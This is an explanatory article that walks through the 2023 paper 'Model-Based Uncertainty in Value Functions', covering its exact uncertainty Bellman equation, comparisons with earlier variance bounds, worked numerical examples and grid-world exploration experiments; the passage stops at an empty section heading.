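# "Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions" (Luis, Bottero, Vinogradska, Berkenkamp and Peters, 2023)

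## The problem and the earlier bounds

*Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) is a paper on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Carlos E. Luis, Alessandro G. Bottero, Julia Vinogradska, Felix Berkenkamp and Jan Peters wrote it at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German Research Center for AI, and published it at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The paper considers an agent that learns a model of its environment from limited data and uses the model to predict how well a given way of acting will do in the long run. It gives an equation whose solution is, under two assumptions, exactly the variance of that prediction. Earlier equations of the same kind gave only upper bounds on this variance.

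Luis was a doctoral student at the time, and Peters was his academic advisor in Darmstadt. He published his thesis, *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), under his full surname, Luis Goncalves, and in it he thanks Vinogradska and Berkenkamp for supervising him at Bosch. Berkenkamp had already worked on a related problem with Sebastian Curi and Andreas Krause in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020).

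### From uncertain models to uncertain values

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there:

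$$V^{\pi,p}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}r(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

A Q-value is the same expectation with the first action fixed as well. Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find these numbers, because values at neighbouring states constrain each other through the Bellman equation:

$$V^{\pi,p}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi,p}(s')\Big].$$

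The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Solving this equation carries the effect of a distant reward back to the current state one step at a time.

In practice the agent does not know $p$. In model-based reinforcement learning, it estimates $p$ from the transitions it has seen and uses the estimate to improve its policy. Luis and colleagues take a Bayesian approach, in which the agent starts with a prior distribution over transition functions and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. This gives a posterior over MDPs, which assigns a probability to each environment the agent might be in. A fixed policy has one value at state $s$ in each of these environments, but that value differs between environments. The paper aims to estimate the variance of this value, $\mathrm{Var}_p[V^{\pi,p}(s)]$, where $p$ ranges over the posterior.

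Luis Goncalves illustrates the setting with a robot that searches a mine for treasure. The numbers used here are invented. The robot stands in front of a rock wall, and its policy is to dig. With probability $p$ it breaks through to a chamber worth 10. Otherwise the tunnel collapses and the episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends with nothing. Suppose the data so far leave two equally likely possibilities, $p=0.2$ and $p=0.8$. Without discounting, the value of digging is then either 2 or 8, with mean 5 and variance 9. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. If the robot digs often enough in the same kind of rock, it will learn which $p$ is right and the variance will shrink to zero.

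Even a robot that knew $p$ could not predict the outcome of a single dig. The return, meaning the reward the robot collects in one episode, is either 10 or 0, and its variance is $100\,p(1-p)$, which is 16 for both candidates. This variance is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or in the policy's choice of actions, and more data cannot remove it. For a robot that doesn't know $p$, the total variance of the return is $9+16=25$.

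Distributional reinforcement learning, as in Bellemare, Dabney and Munos's *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), studies the second kind of spread, the distribution of the return, as in the lottery between 10 and nothing. Luis and colleagues study the spread between 2 and 8. The two fields use similar mathematics, and Sobel showed in 1982 that the higher moments of the return satisfy a Bellman equation of their own. The distinction matters for exploration, because an agent should explore where its ignorance is large. If it mistakes noise for ignorance, it may keep returning to a place that is unpredictable but already well understood.

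### Adding variances, and adding standard deviations

The obvious way to find the variance of the value is to sample many models from the posterior, solve the Bellman equation for each and compare the resulting values, but this takes a lot of computation in a large environment. A recursion would take less computation. It would calculate how uncertain each transition is, then pass those local uncertainties back to earlier states, as the Bellman equation does with rewards. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018) proposed such a recursion, the uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*.

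They were motivated by a flaw in a popular way of exploring. Many algorithms follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. They add a bonus to the reward of poorly known states and actions, then follow the policy that looks best with the bonuses included. The bonus is typically proportional to the standard deviation of the reward estimate at that state, and the bonuses add up along the agent's path. But when errors are independent, their variances add up, not their standard deviations. For example, if the errors at four steps are independent and each has variance 1, their sum has variance 4 and standard deviation 2, whereas adding the four standard deviations gives 4.

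O'Donoghue and colleagues turn this into a small decision problem. At the start the agent has two actions, and it knows where each leads but not what the rewards are. One action gives a single reward with variance $\sigma^2$ and ends the episode. The other leads into a chain of $H$ states, each with an independent reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. After the agent has tried each action $n$ times, its uncertainty about the two is the same:

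$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\quad\text{for the single reward,}\qquad \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma^2}{Hn}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\quad\text{for the chain.}$$

The bonuses are not the same. The single reward earns a bonus of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the chain earns

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}},$$

which is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. To bring the two bonuses level, the agent has to take the chain $H$ times as often as the single reward, and if the chain is the worse choice, all those trips are wasted.

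They also ran the problem with $H=10$ and an expected reward of 1 for the single step and 0 for the chain, averaging over 500 random seeds. The agent with the UBE soon settled on the better action, while the agent with bonuses took much longer and accumulated far more regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy). The comparison is not fully controlled, because the first agent chose its actions by random sampling and the second by a fixed rule with a bonus that grows slowly over time. However, the arithmetic of the chain does not depend on the experiment.

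### The first uncertainty Bellman equation

Write $\bar p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the average transition probability under the posterior, and let $h$ count the steps of an episode. The UBE of O'Donoghue and colleagues is then

$$u^{h}(s,a)=\nu^{h}(s,a)+\sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,u^{h+1}(s',a').$$

It has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation in which the local uncertainty $\nu$ takes the place of the reward. (With discounting, the factor is $\gamma^2$ rather than $\gamma$, because scaling a quantity by $\gamma$ scales its variance by $\gamma^2$.) The local uncertainty is

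$$\nu^{h}(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}[r(s,a)]+Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(s'\mid s,a)]}{\bar p(s'\mid s,a)},$$

where the variances are again over the posterior and $Q_{\max}$ is the largest size that any Q-value could have: the length of the episode times the largest possible reward.

Their theorem covers environments with bounded rewards in which the agent never visits a state twice in one episode. Under these conditions, the equation has exactly one solution, which is at least as large as the true posterior variance of the Q-value for every state and action. The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, where no uncertainty remains and the bound holds trivially. At each earlier step, the true variance is at most the local term plus the average variance at the next step, so replacing the next step's variance with an upper bound still gives an upper bound.

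O'Donoghue and colleagues treat each Q-value as a bell curve centred on the posterior mean, with variance $u$. The agent draws one number from each curve and takes the action with the highest draw. They built this rule into DQN, a deep-learning agent for Atari video games that normally explores by the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which occasionally replaces the chosen action with a random one. Replacing $\epsilon$-greedy with the new rule improved DQN's results on 51 of 57 games. The median score rose from 79% of a human expert's to 95%, and to 126% in a version that carried uncertainty back over 150 steps at once. That version's mean score fell well below plain DQN's, though a single game, Atlantis, distorts the means.

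It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the theorem. The games break its assumptions, and the authors call the method a heuristic in that setting. The agent also used a rough proxy for the number of earlier visits in place of the formula for $\nu$, scaled by a constant that the authors chose by trying several. *Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), which builds on the UBE, justifies such tuning on the grounds that the constant that would guarantee the bound makes it too loose in most cases.

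The mine example shows why the bound is loose. The probabilities of breaking through and of a collapse each have mean 0.5 and variance 0.09. With $Q_{\max}=10$, the most that anything in this mine is worth, the formula gives $100\times(0.09/0.5+0.09/0.5)=36$, against a true variance of 9. If another part of the mine held a chamber worth 100, $Q_{\max}$ would rise to 100 and the bound at the old wall would rise to 3,600, although nothing about that wall would have changed.

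Efstratios Markou and Carl Edward Rasmussen tested the bound in *Bayesian methods for efficient Reinforcement Learning in tabular problems* (NeurIPS *Workshop on biological AND artificial reinforcement learning*, 2019). Tabular problems are small enough for the agent to keep a separate entry for every state and action. Luis and colleagues report that the bound was loose in practice too, and that the inflated variance raised the agent's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with acting optimally. This fits the chain example, since an agent that overestimates its uncertainty spends too long exploring options it could already have ruled out.

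### The POMBU bound

The repair came from Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*. They kept the recursion and replaced the local term. Where O'Donoghue and colleagues multiply the uncertainty of a transition by the largest value conceivable anywhere, Zhou and colleagues weigh it by the values that the agent actually expects at the next states. In the notation of Luis and colleagues, with known rewards and with $\bar V^\pi$ for the posterior mean of the value, the new local uncertainty is

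$$w(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[\bar V^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big],$$

where the inner average is over the action and next state within one environment $p$, and the variance is over the posterior. The recursion takes its next states from the average environment $\bar p$, as before, and becomes

$$W^{\pi}(s)=\gamma^2\Big(w(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[W^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big).$$

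Its solution $W^\pi$ is still an upper bound on the variance of the value, and Zhou and colleagues proved it tighter than the first one. If two possible next states have the same value, uncertainty about which one the agent will reach no longer matters. At the rock wall, $w$ is the variance of $10p$, which is 9, the correct answer. A rich chamber elsewhere in the mine does not affect it.

Zhou and colleagues called their algorithm POMBU, for Policy Optimization with Model-Based Uncertainty, so $W^\pi$ is known as the POMBU bound. Unlike O'Donoghue and colleagues, they were concerned that a policy trained inside a learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes and then do badly in the real environment. So they wanted each update to have a high probability of being a real improvement. Their objective is the expected gain of the new policy over the old one, minus a multiple of the estimated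 standard deviation of that gain. This penalty makes the agent change its behaviour less where its Q-values are uncertain. The same estimate, with the sign reversed, gave the agent a bonus when it was collecting new data. They also pointed out that the recursion needs only one value function, whereas comparing sampled models directly needs one for each model.

The bound is exact at the rock wall because the chamber's value is known. Suppose instead that the chamber is worth 8 or 12, with equal probability and independently of $p$. (The original version of $w$ also covers uncertain rewards.) Digging is then worth 1.6, 2.4, 6.4 or 9.6 in the four possible mines, and the variance of these values is 10.36. The recursion starts with the chamber's variance of 4. It carries half of this back to the wall, because the expected probability of getting through is one half, and adds the local term of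 9. This gives a bound of 11, above the true variance.

An excess of 0.64 is small, but it arises at a single step, and each step of a longer task can add its own excess. Zhou and colleagues had shown that their bound was valid and improved on the first, but not how far it lay above the true variance or why. Luis and colleagues found that the recursion leaves out the aleatoric noise of the environment and the policy.

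## The exact equation, worked through on a four-state example

A short calculation shows where the excess of 0.64 at the rock wall comes from. The robot gets through with an unknown probability $p$ and finds a chamber of unknown value $X$, so digging is worth $pX$. Because $p$ and $X$ are independent,

$$\mathrm{Var}[pX]=\bar X^2\,\mathrm{Var}[p]+\mathbb{E}[p^2]\,\mathrm{Var}[X],$$

which is $9+0.34\times 4=10.36$. The POMBU recursion also starts from the 9, but it multiplies the chamber's variance by $\mathbb{E}[p]=0.5$ where the correct factor is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]=0.34$. The difference between the two factors is $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single attempt that either succeeds or fails. That is the missing aleatoric noise. Luis and colleagues worked out the correction for any number of actions and next states.

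### The two assumptions

The formula for $\mathrm{Var}[pX]$ requires $p$ and $X$ to be independent. Similarly, the general result requires the value of a next state to be independent of the probability of reaching it, and two assumptions ensure that it is.

1. *Independent transitions.* The transition probabilities out of different states are independent under the posterior. Whatever the robot learns about the rock at one wall tells it nothing about the rock at another.
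2. *No revisits.* The agent never visits the same state twice in one episode.

Suppose the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. The value of $s'$ depends only on the transitions out of $s'$ and out of the states that can follow it. By the second assumption, $s$ is not one of these states, and by the first, their transition probabilities are independent of those out of $s$. So $V^{\pi,p}(s')$ is independent of $p(s'\mid s,a)$. The posterior mean of the value, $\bar V^\pi$, therefore equals the value in the average environment $\bar p$, and the agent can find it by solving one ordinary Bellman equation.

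Luis and colleagues took both assumptions from earlier work. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived the independence from the ban on revisits alone, tacitly assuming the other, while Zhou and colleagues stated both.

The original proof of independence contains a slip. It shows that the path after $s'$ never returns to $s'$, but it needs to show that the path never returns to $s$. The result still holds because the assumption that no state is revisited rules out both. The argument is cleaner in the extended version, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023). There, the first assumption covers the whole vector of transition probabilities for each state-action pair, whereas the original compared single entries for the same action and next state. The assumption that no state is revisited now applies to every environment that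 the posterior allows. The new proof writes the probability of a path as a product with one transition probability per step. These factors are independent because each comes from a different state. Removing the factor for the step out of $s$ leaves the part that determines the value of $s'$. The proof also states explicitly that the policy must not depend on the unknown $p$.

### Deriving the equation

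Theorem 1 of the paper states that under these assumptions the variance of the value, $U^\pi(s)=\mathrm{Var}_p[V^{\pi,p}(s)]$, satisfies

$$U^{\pi}(s)=\gamma^2\Big(u(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[U^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big),$$

with the local uncertainty

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[\bar V^{\pi}(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V^{\pi,p}(s')\big]\Big].$$

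A subscript $p$ alone still means the environment varies over the posterior. The subscript $a,s'\sim\pi,p$ means the environment is fixed and only the next action and state are random. If $\bar p$ replaces $p$, the fixed environment is the average one.

The proof begins with the ordinary Bellman equation. Let $M_p$ be the expected value of the next state in environment $p$:

$$M_p=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi,p}(s').$$

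The value of $s$ is a known reward plus $\gamma M_p$. A known reward adds no variance, so

$$U^\pi(s)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}_p[M_p^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}_p[M_p]\big)^2\Big).$$

Both squares are squares of averages over next states. The square of an average is the average of the squares minus the variance, and for a fixed environment this gives

$$M_p^2=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi,p}(s')^2-\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V^{\pi,p}(s')\big].$$

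Now average over the posterior. Independence allows the average of $p$ times $V^2$ to be split into the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[M_p^2]=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[V^{\pi,p}(s')^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V^{\pi,p}(s')\big]\Big].$$

(Zero correlation between $p$ and $V$ would not be enough here, because of the square. The 2023 paper states its lemma as zero correlation, although its proof aims at independence, and Luis Goncalves later restated the lemma accordingly in his thesis.) By the same two moves,

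$$\big(\mathbb{E}_p[M_p]\big)^2=\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V^\pi(s')^2-\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[\bar V^\pi(s')\big].$$

When we subtract this from the previous line, each next state contributes its posterior variance, $U^\pi(s')=\mathbb{E}_p[V^2]-\bar V^2$, to the sums. The two remaining variances make up $u(s)$. This completes the proof.

The result is exact because no step in the argument uses an inequality. The local term $u$ takes the place of a reward, as in the earlier recursions, so Luis and colleagues also call it the uncertainty reward.

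"Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions" also extends the theorem to unknown rewards and to Q-values. If the rewards are unknown as well as the transitions, the right-hand side gains a term for the variance of the expected immediate reward. This extension assumes that rewards at different states are independent of each other, and that the reward for each state and action is independent of the transition that follows. For Q-values the derivation is the same, except that the first action is fixed and the sums and variances are over both the next state and the next action.

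### The gap to the POMBU bound

Theorem 2 compares $u$ with the local uncertainty $w$ of Zhou and colleagues. Drawing a next state from the average environment $\bar p$ amounts to drawing an environment from the posterior and then a next state from that environment. The variance of $\bar V^\pi(s')$ under $\bar p$ is therefore the sum of an epistemic part, due to the choice of environment, and an aleatoric part, due to chance within it:

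$$w(s)+\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[\bar V^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big]=\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar p}\big[\bar V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

Putting this into the definition of $u$ gives $u(s)=w(s)-g(s)$, where

$$g(s)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[V^{\pi,p}(s')\big]-\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[\bar V^{\pi}(s')\big]\Big].$$

It is not obvious from this formula that $g$ is never negative. To see it, write $D(s')=V^{\pi,p}(s')-\bar V^\pi(s')$ for the amount by which a next state's value differs from its posterior mean. The variance of $V=\bar V+D$ is the variance of $\bar V$, plus the variance of $D$, plus twice their covariance. Since $D$ averages zero and is independent of the transition out of $s$, the covariance averages zero over the posterior. What remains is

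$$g(s)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,p}\big[D(s')\big]\Big],$$

an average of variances, which cannot be negative. Luis and colleagues reach the same expression by a longer route. It follows that $u\le w$ at every state. Both recursions pass uncertainty back with the same weights, so the solution with $w$ is at least as large as the solution with $u$. This is a new proof that the POMBU bound is a bound, and it also says by how much the bound is too high.

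The gap is zero when $D$ is the same at every next state the agent might reach. This happens when the environment and policy are both deterministic, because only one next state is possible, even if the agent does not yet know which. It also happens when the values after a step are already known, even if the step is random. Zhou and colleagues used deterministic models in their implementation, so within those models only the randomness of the policy could create a gap.

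### Four states, two unknown probabilities

Luis and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a process in which the agent has no choices. From $s_0$ it moves to $s_2$ with probability $\delta$ and otherwise to $s_1$. From $s_2$ it moves to $s_3$ with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to a terminal state. Under the posterior, $\delta$ is either 0.7 or 0.6 and $\beta$ is either 0.5 or 0.4, with all four combinations equally likely. The values used below are a reconstruction that reproduces the published results up to rounding. In this reconstruction, $s_3$ has value 100, $s_1$ and the terminal state have value 0, and there is no discounting.

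At $s_2$ the value is $100\beta$, which is 50 or 40, with mean 45 and variance 25. The step out of $s_2$ is highly random, but the values of $s_3$ and the terminal state are known, so the gap there is zero and $u(s_2)=w(s_2)=25$.

At $s_0$ the value is $\delta$ times the value of $s_2$. The four possible environments give 35, 28, 30 and 24, with mean 29.25 and variance 15.69. To get the same number from the recursion, start with the uncertainty about $\delta$:

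$$w(s_0)=45^2\times\mathrm{Var}[\delta]=2025\times0.0025=5.06.$$

The value of $s_2$ is 5 above or below its mean, and the value of $s_1$ is certain. The gap is therefore

$$g(s_0)=\mathbb{E}[\delta(1-\delta)]\times25=0.225\times25=5.63.$$

This makes the local uncertainty $u(s_0)=5.06-5.63=-0.56$. The recursion adds the variance of $s_2$ multiplied by the mean probability of reaching it, $0.65\times25=16.25$, which gives 15.69, the true variance. Using $w$ in place of $u$ gives 21.31.

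| | $s_0$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Local uncertainty in the POMBU bound, $w$ | 5.06 | 25 |
| Gap, $g$ | 5.63 | 0 |
| Local uncertainty in the exact equation, $u$ | −0.56 | 25 |
| True variance | 15.69 | 25 |
| POMBU bound | 21.31 | 25 |
| 2018 bound, with values capped at 100 | 175.5 | 101.0 |

The POMBU bound at $s_0$ is 36% higher than the true variance. An optimistic agent uses the standard deviation, which the bound overestimates by 17% (4.62 against 3.96). The bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues, which Luis and colleagues do not compute for this example, is about eleven times the true variance. POMBU, by Zhou and colleagues, therefore removes most of that excess, and the exact equation removes the rest.

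### How a local uncertainty can be negative

The uncertainty $u$ can be negative because it is a correction that ensures the recursion gives the correct result, not a variance. Luis and colleagues call the negative values surprising.

Suppose the agent knew that $\delta=0.65$. The value of $s_0$ would be 0.65 times the value of $s_2$, so its variance would be $0.65^2\times25=10.56$. The recursion instead gives $0.65\times25=16.25$ before the local term is added, because a Bellman equation weights the next state's variance by its probability, not by the probability squared. The local term must subtract the difference, so $u(s_0)=-5.69$ even though the transition out of $s_0$ is fully known. In the original example, the uncertainty about $\delta$ adds 5.06 to the local term, which almost cancels this subtraction. The variance $U^\pi$ is never negative as long as the assumptions hold.

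This also means that $w$, rather than $u$, measures how much there is to learn at $s$; $w(s)$ falls to zero when the agent knows the transition. The agent has to solve the recursion before exploring, because using $u$ alone as an exploration bonus would penalise it for passing through $s_0$ on the way to the uncertain $s_2$.

The definition in Theorem 1 gives $u(s_0)$ as $460.69-461.25$, a small difference between two large numbers. Writing it as $w$ minus the average variance of $D$ gives $5.06-5.63$. The second form should be less affected by sampling error, and Luis and colleagues use it in their main experiments, where they estimate these quantities from a few sampled models.

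### When a state can be visited twice

Taken literally, the ban on revisits excludes nearly every interesting task, since a robot that can turn round can return to where it was. Luis and colleagues call the assumption "non-restrictive" because any task with a fixed number of steps can be rewritten without cycles by adding the time step to the state. "At the wall at step 3" and "at the wall at step 7" then become different states. O'Donoghue and colleagues had made the same argument, and Zhou and colleagues relied on it when they called the assumption weak.

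The rewriting removes the cycles, but it can break the other assumption, that the transition probabilities at different states are independent. The wall at step 3 and the wall at step 7 are the same wall, with the same unknown probability of breaking through. An agent that learns this probability at one copy also knows it at the other, so the two copies' transition probabilities are perfectly correlated.

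A small calculation, which is not in any of the papers, shows how much this matters. An agent in a single state must succeed twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, and each attempt succeeds with the same unknown probability $p$, either 0.6 or 0.7 with equal chance. There is no discounting. The value at the start is $p^2$, so it is 0.36 or 0.49, and its variance is 0.0042. Adding the time step gives two copies of the state. The later copy has value $p$, with mean 0.65 and variance 0.0025. At the earlier copy the formulas give:

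| | Variance at the start |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.0042 |
| Exact equation, with $u$ as defined in Theorem 1 | 0.0031 |
| POMBU bound | 0.0027 |
| Exact equation, with $u$ in the form used in the experiments | 0.0021 |

None of them is right, and the POMBU bound is no longer an upper bound. The two expressions for $u$, which are equal under the assumptions, now differ. The gap $g$, as Theorem 2 defines it, is $-0.0004$, so the exact equation gives a larger value than its supposed upper bound.

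The 0.0021 is the correct variance for a different problem, in which the two attempts have separate unknown probabilities. An agent could model its task that way, and the theorem would then be exact for its beliefs. But it would have to learn about the same wall separately for every time step, and it would be overconfident about the real task. Errors that come from one shared $p$ rise and fall together, so their standard deviations add, not their variances. If the reward required $H$ successes in a row and the range of $p$ were narrow, treating the attempts as independent would understate the variance by a factor of about $H$.

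Theorem 1 can also overestimate the variance. If the agent earned its reward by succeeding once and then failing, a high $p$ would make the success more likely but the failure less likely. The value would be 0.24 or 0.21, with a variance of 0.0002, while Theorem 1 would give 0.0008.

The extended paper still calls the ban on revisits non-restrictive. Luis Goncalves dropped that word from the same passage in his thesis, and writes there that the results do not hold in general for MDPs with cycles and that copying states gives only an approximation. He also adds a third assumption, that every episode reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of steps, because an episode cannot continue indefinitely through a finite set of states without revisiting one. He attributes the approximation error to cutting the episode short and says that it shrinks as the number of steps grows. But the example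 above has only two steps and is not cut short, so its error has another source. In his concluding chapter, he still describes the required independence as unrestrictive for tabular problems, which include this example.

The usual ways of learning a model also break the assumptions. In tabular problems, Luis and colleagues use a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over probabilities, which leaves some chance of moving from any state to any other, including one already visited. A neural network generalises between states, so data about one transition change its predictions for others, and the transitions are no longer independent. Luis Goncalves suggests looking for wider families of MDPs, such as linear ones, in which some recursion for the variance still holds, but he acknowledges that no such equation may exist without the present assumptions.

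## Optimistic exploration in grid worlds and continuous control

The agents in the 2023 experiments learn their models in ways that break the assumptions of Theorem 1, so the experiments test the exact equation as an approximation. Luis and colleagues use it for optimistic exploration. Before each episode $t$, the agent looks for the policy

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\;\bar Q^{\pi}_t+\lambda\sqrt{\hat U^{\pi}_t},$$

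where $\bar Q^\pi_t$ is the posterior mean of the Q-values, $\hat U^\pi_t$ is an estimate of their posterior variance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the agent favours uncertain options. The main experiments all use $\lambda=1$. The agent takes the square root only after the recursion has added up the variances, so it avoids the error in the chain example.

### The algorithm

In a grid world, the agent finds this policy as follows.

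1. It samples $N$ environments from the posterior, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. The default is $N=5$.
2. It solves the Bellman equation for the current policy in each sampled environment. This gives $N$ sets of Q-values and their mean.
3. It estimates the variance of the Q-values.
4. It changes the policy to take the action with the highest mean plus $\lambda$ standard deviations in every state. It then evaluates the new policy in the same way, and stops when the policy no longer changes or after 40 rounds.

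The agent follows the resulting policy for one episode and updates its posterior with what it saw.

Luis and colleagues compare three methods for step 3. The first, the ensemble variance, is the variance of the $N$ sampled Q-values. The second solves the recursion for the POMBU bound, and the third solves the exact UBE. In total, the ensemble variance requires solving $N+1$ Bellman equations, the POMBU bound 2 and the exact UBE $N+2$.

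The ensemble variance doesn't depend on either of the theorem's assumptions, so with enough samples it approaches the true posterior variance even if the agent can revisit states. With five samples, though, it is very noisy. If the values are normally distributed, the typical error is about 70% of the true variance. This matters for an optimistic agent because it tends to choose actions it overrates. The recursions also rely on sampled models, but they combine local uncertainties from many states, so some of the sampling errors probably cancel.

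### When the variance comes out negative

The local uncertainty $u$ in the exact UBE is sometimes negative by design. Under the assumptions, the uncertainty carried back from later states is always large enough to keep the total variance from being negative. When the assumptions don't hold, the UBE can return a negative variance, which has no real square root.

This can happen in the earlier example of two attempts that share one unknown probability if a gate is added in front of them (the gate is not in the papers either). The gate opens with a known probability of 1/4, and otherwise the episode ends with nothing. Without the gate, the true variance is 0.0042, but the recursion in the form used for the experiments gives 0.0021. With the gate, the recursion carries back a quarter of 0.0021, about 0.0005, and subtracts a correction for the gate's randomness, which is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac34\times0.0042$,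 or about 0.0008. The result is −0.0003, while the true variance is +0.0003. The result is negative because the correction reflects the full spread of the values, while the variance carried back is too small.

Luis and colleagues deal with this by clipping $u$ to $\max(u_{\min},u)$. If $u_{\min}=0$, the recursion has no negative inputs, so its solution cannot be negative. When the assumptions hold, the clipped solution lies between the true variance and the POMBU bound. In the four-state example, clipping raises $u(s_0)$ from −0.56 to 0 and the variance from 15.69 to 16.25, still well below the POMBU bound of 21.31. The method labelled exact-ube in the experiments is therefore also an upper bound, though tighter than POMBU's.

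For DeepSea, the first of the two grid worlds, Luis et al. set $u_{\min}=-0.05$ because it improved the results. They argue that negative terms are legitimate there because the agent can never return to a state. That is true of the real environment, but not of the models the agent samples, because of the Dirichlet prior. The other two methods had no such setting to adjust.

### DeepSea

DeepSea is a grid of $L\times L$ cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and at each step moves down one row and either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/L$, and reaching the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1. The best policy is to go right every time, but until the agent has found the reward, it sees only the penalty for going right. On a grid of size 40, an agent moving at random would reach the corner about once in a trillion episodes.

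The comparison included posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Osband, Russo and Van Roy analysed in 2013. Before each episode, a PSRL agent samples one environment from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for it. The agent needs no exploration bonus, because while it knows little, the sampled environments differ widely and lead it to different places. The sampled environments become more alike as it learns.

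Each agent played 1,000 episodes on grids of size $L$ from 10 to 40, with five random seeds. To speed up learning, Luis and colleagues counted every observed transition $L$ times for all methods. Their Dirichlet prior has parameter $1/\sqrt S$ for each of $S$ possible next states, so the whole prior weighs as much as $\sqrt S$ observations, which is $L$ because DeepSea has $L^2$ states. A single visit, counted $L$ times, therefore raises the mean probability of the observed next state to about one half, and nine visits raise it to 0.9. Without the repeated counting, reaching 0.9 on a grid of size 40 would take 360 visits.

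The exact UBE had the lowest regret at every size. It also needed the fewest episodes before the agent had found the reward in a tenth of its episodes so far. All three optimistic methods learned faster than PSRL. The different ways of writing $u$, which are no longer equal once the assumptions fail, gave similar results.

The exact UBE did better than the POMBU bound in DeepSea, even though DeepSea is deterministic and the two equations agree when the environment and the policy are both deterministic. The equations differ here because they depend on the environments in the agent's posterior, which include stochastic ones. After one visit, a typical sampled model sends the agent to the observed cell about half the time and otherwise to some other cell of the grid. The values of those cells are uncertain too, so the gap between the equations is positive. The gap would have disappeared if the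 prior had allowed only deterministic models.

### Seven rooms

The second grid world has seven connected rooms of 5 by 5 cells, with 181 states in total. The agent starts in the centre of the middle room, which gives a reward of 0.01. The reward is 0.1 at the centre of the leftmost room and 1 at the centre of the rightmost room. An episode lasts 40 steps. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise to a random neighbouring cell. It can return to earlier cells, so the real environment also violates the assumption that the agent never revisits a state.

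The exact UBE again had the lowest regret over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, well below that of PSRL. Luis and colleagues call this remarkable because Tiapkin and colleagues found in 2022 that PSRL did better than optimistic methods in similar environments. The ensemble variance did much worse than either recursion. Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger variance estimates, which kept the agent exploring for longer.

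That explanation requires the ensemble variance to be systematically larger than the clipped recursion's estimate. This would not be expected if the assumptions held and sampling error were small, because the recursion could not then fall below the true variance. But in the seven rooms the agent may revisit a cell within an episode, and the recursion can then understate the variance, as it does for the two attempts. The exact UBE may therefore have done better partly because its bonus was too small.

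A smaller bonus can reduce regret even if it is less accurate. Luis Goncalves reports tests on DeepSea with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2 and 3, and the regret of every optimistic method rose with $\lambda$. The exact UBE did best overall, but every method did better with smaller bonuses, so the others might have caught up with $\lambda$ below 1. Comparing the methods, each at its best $\lambda$, would separate the effect of the estimate's accuracy from that of its size.

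### The neural version

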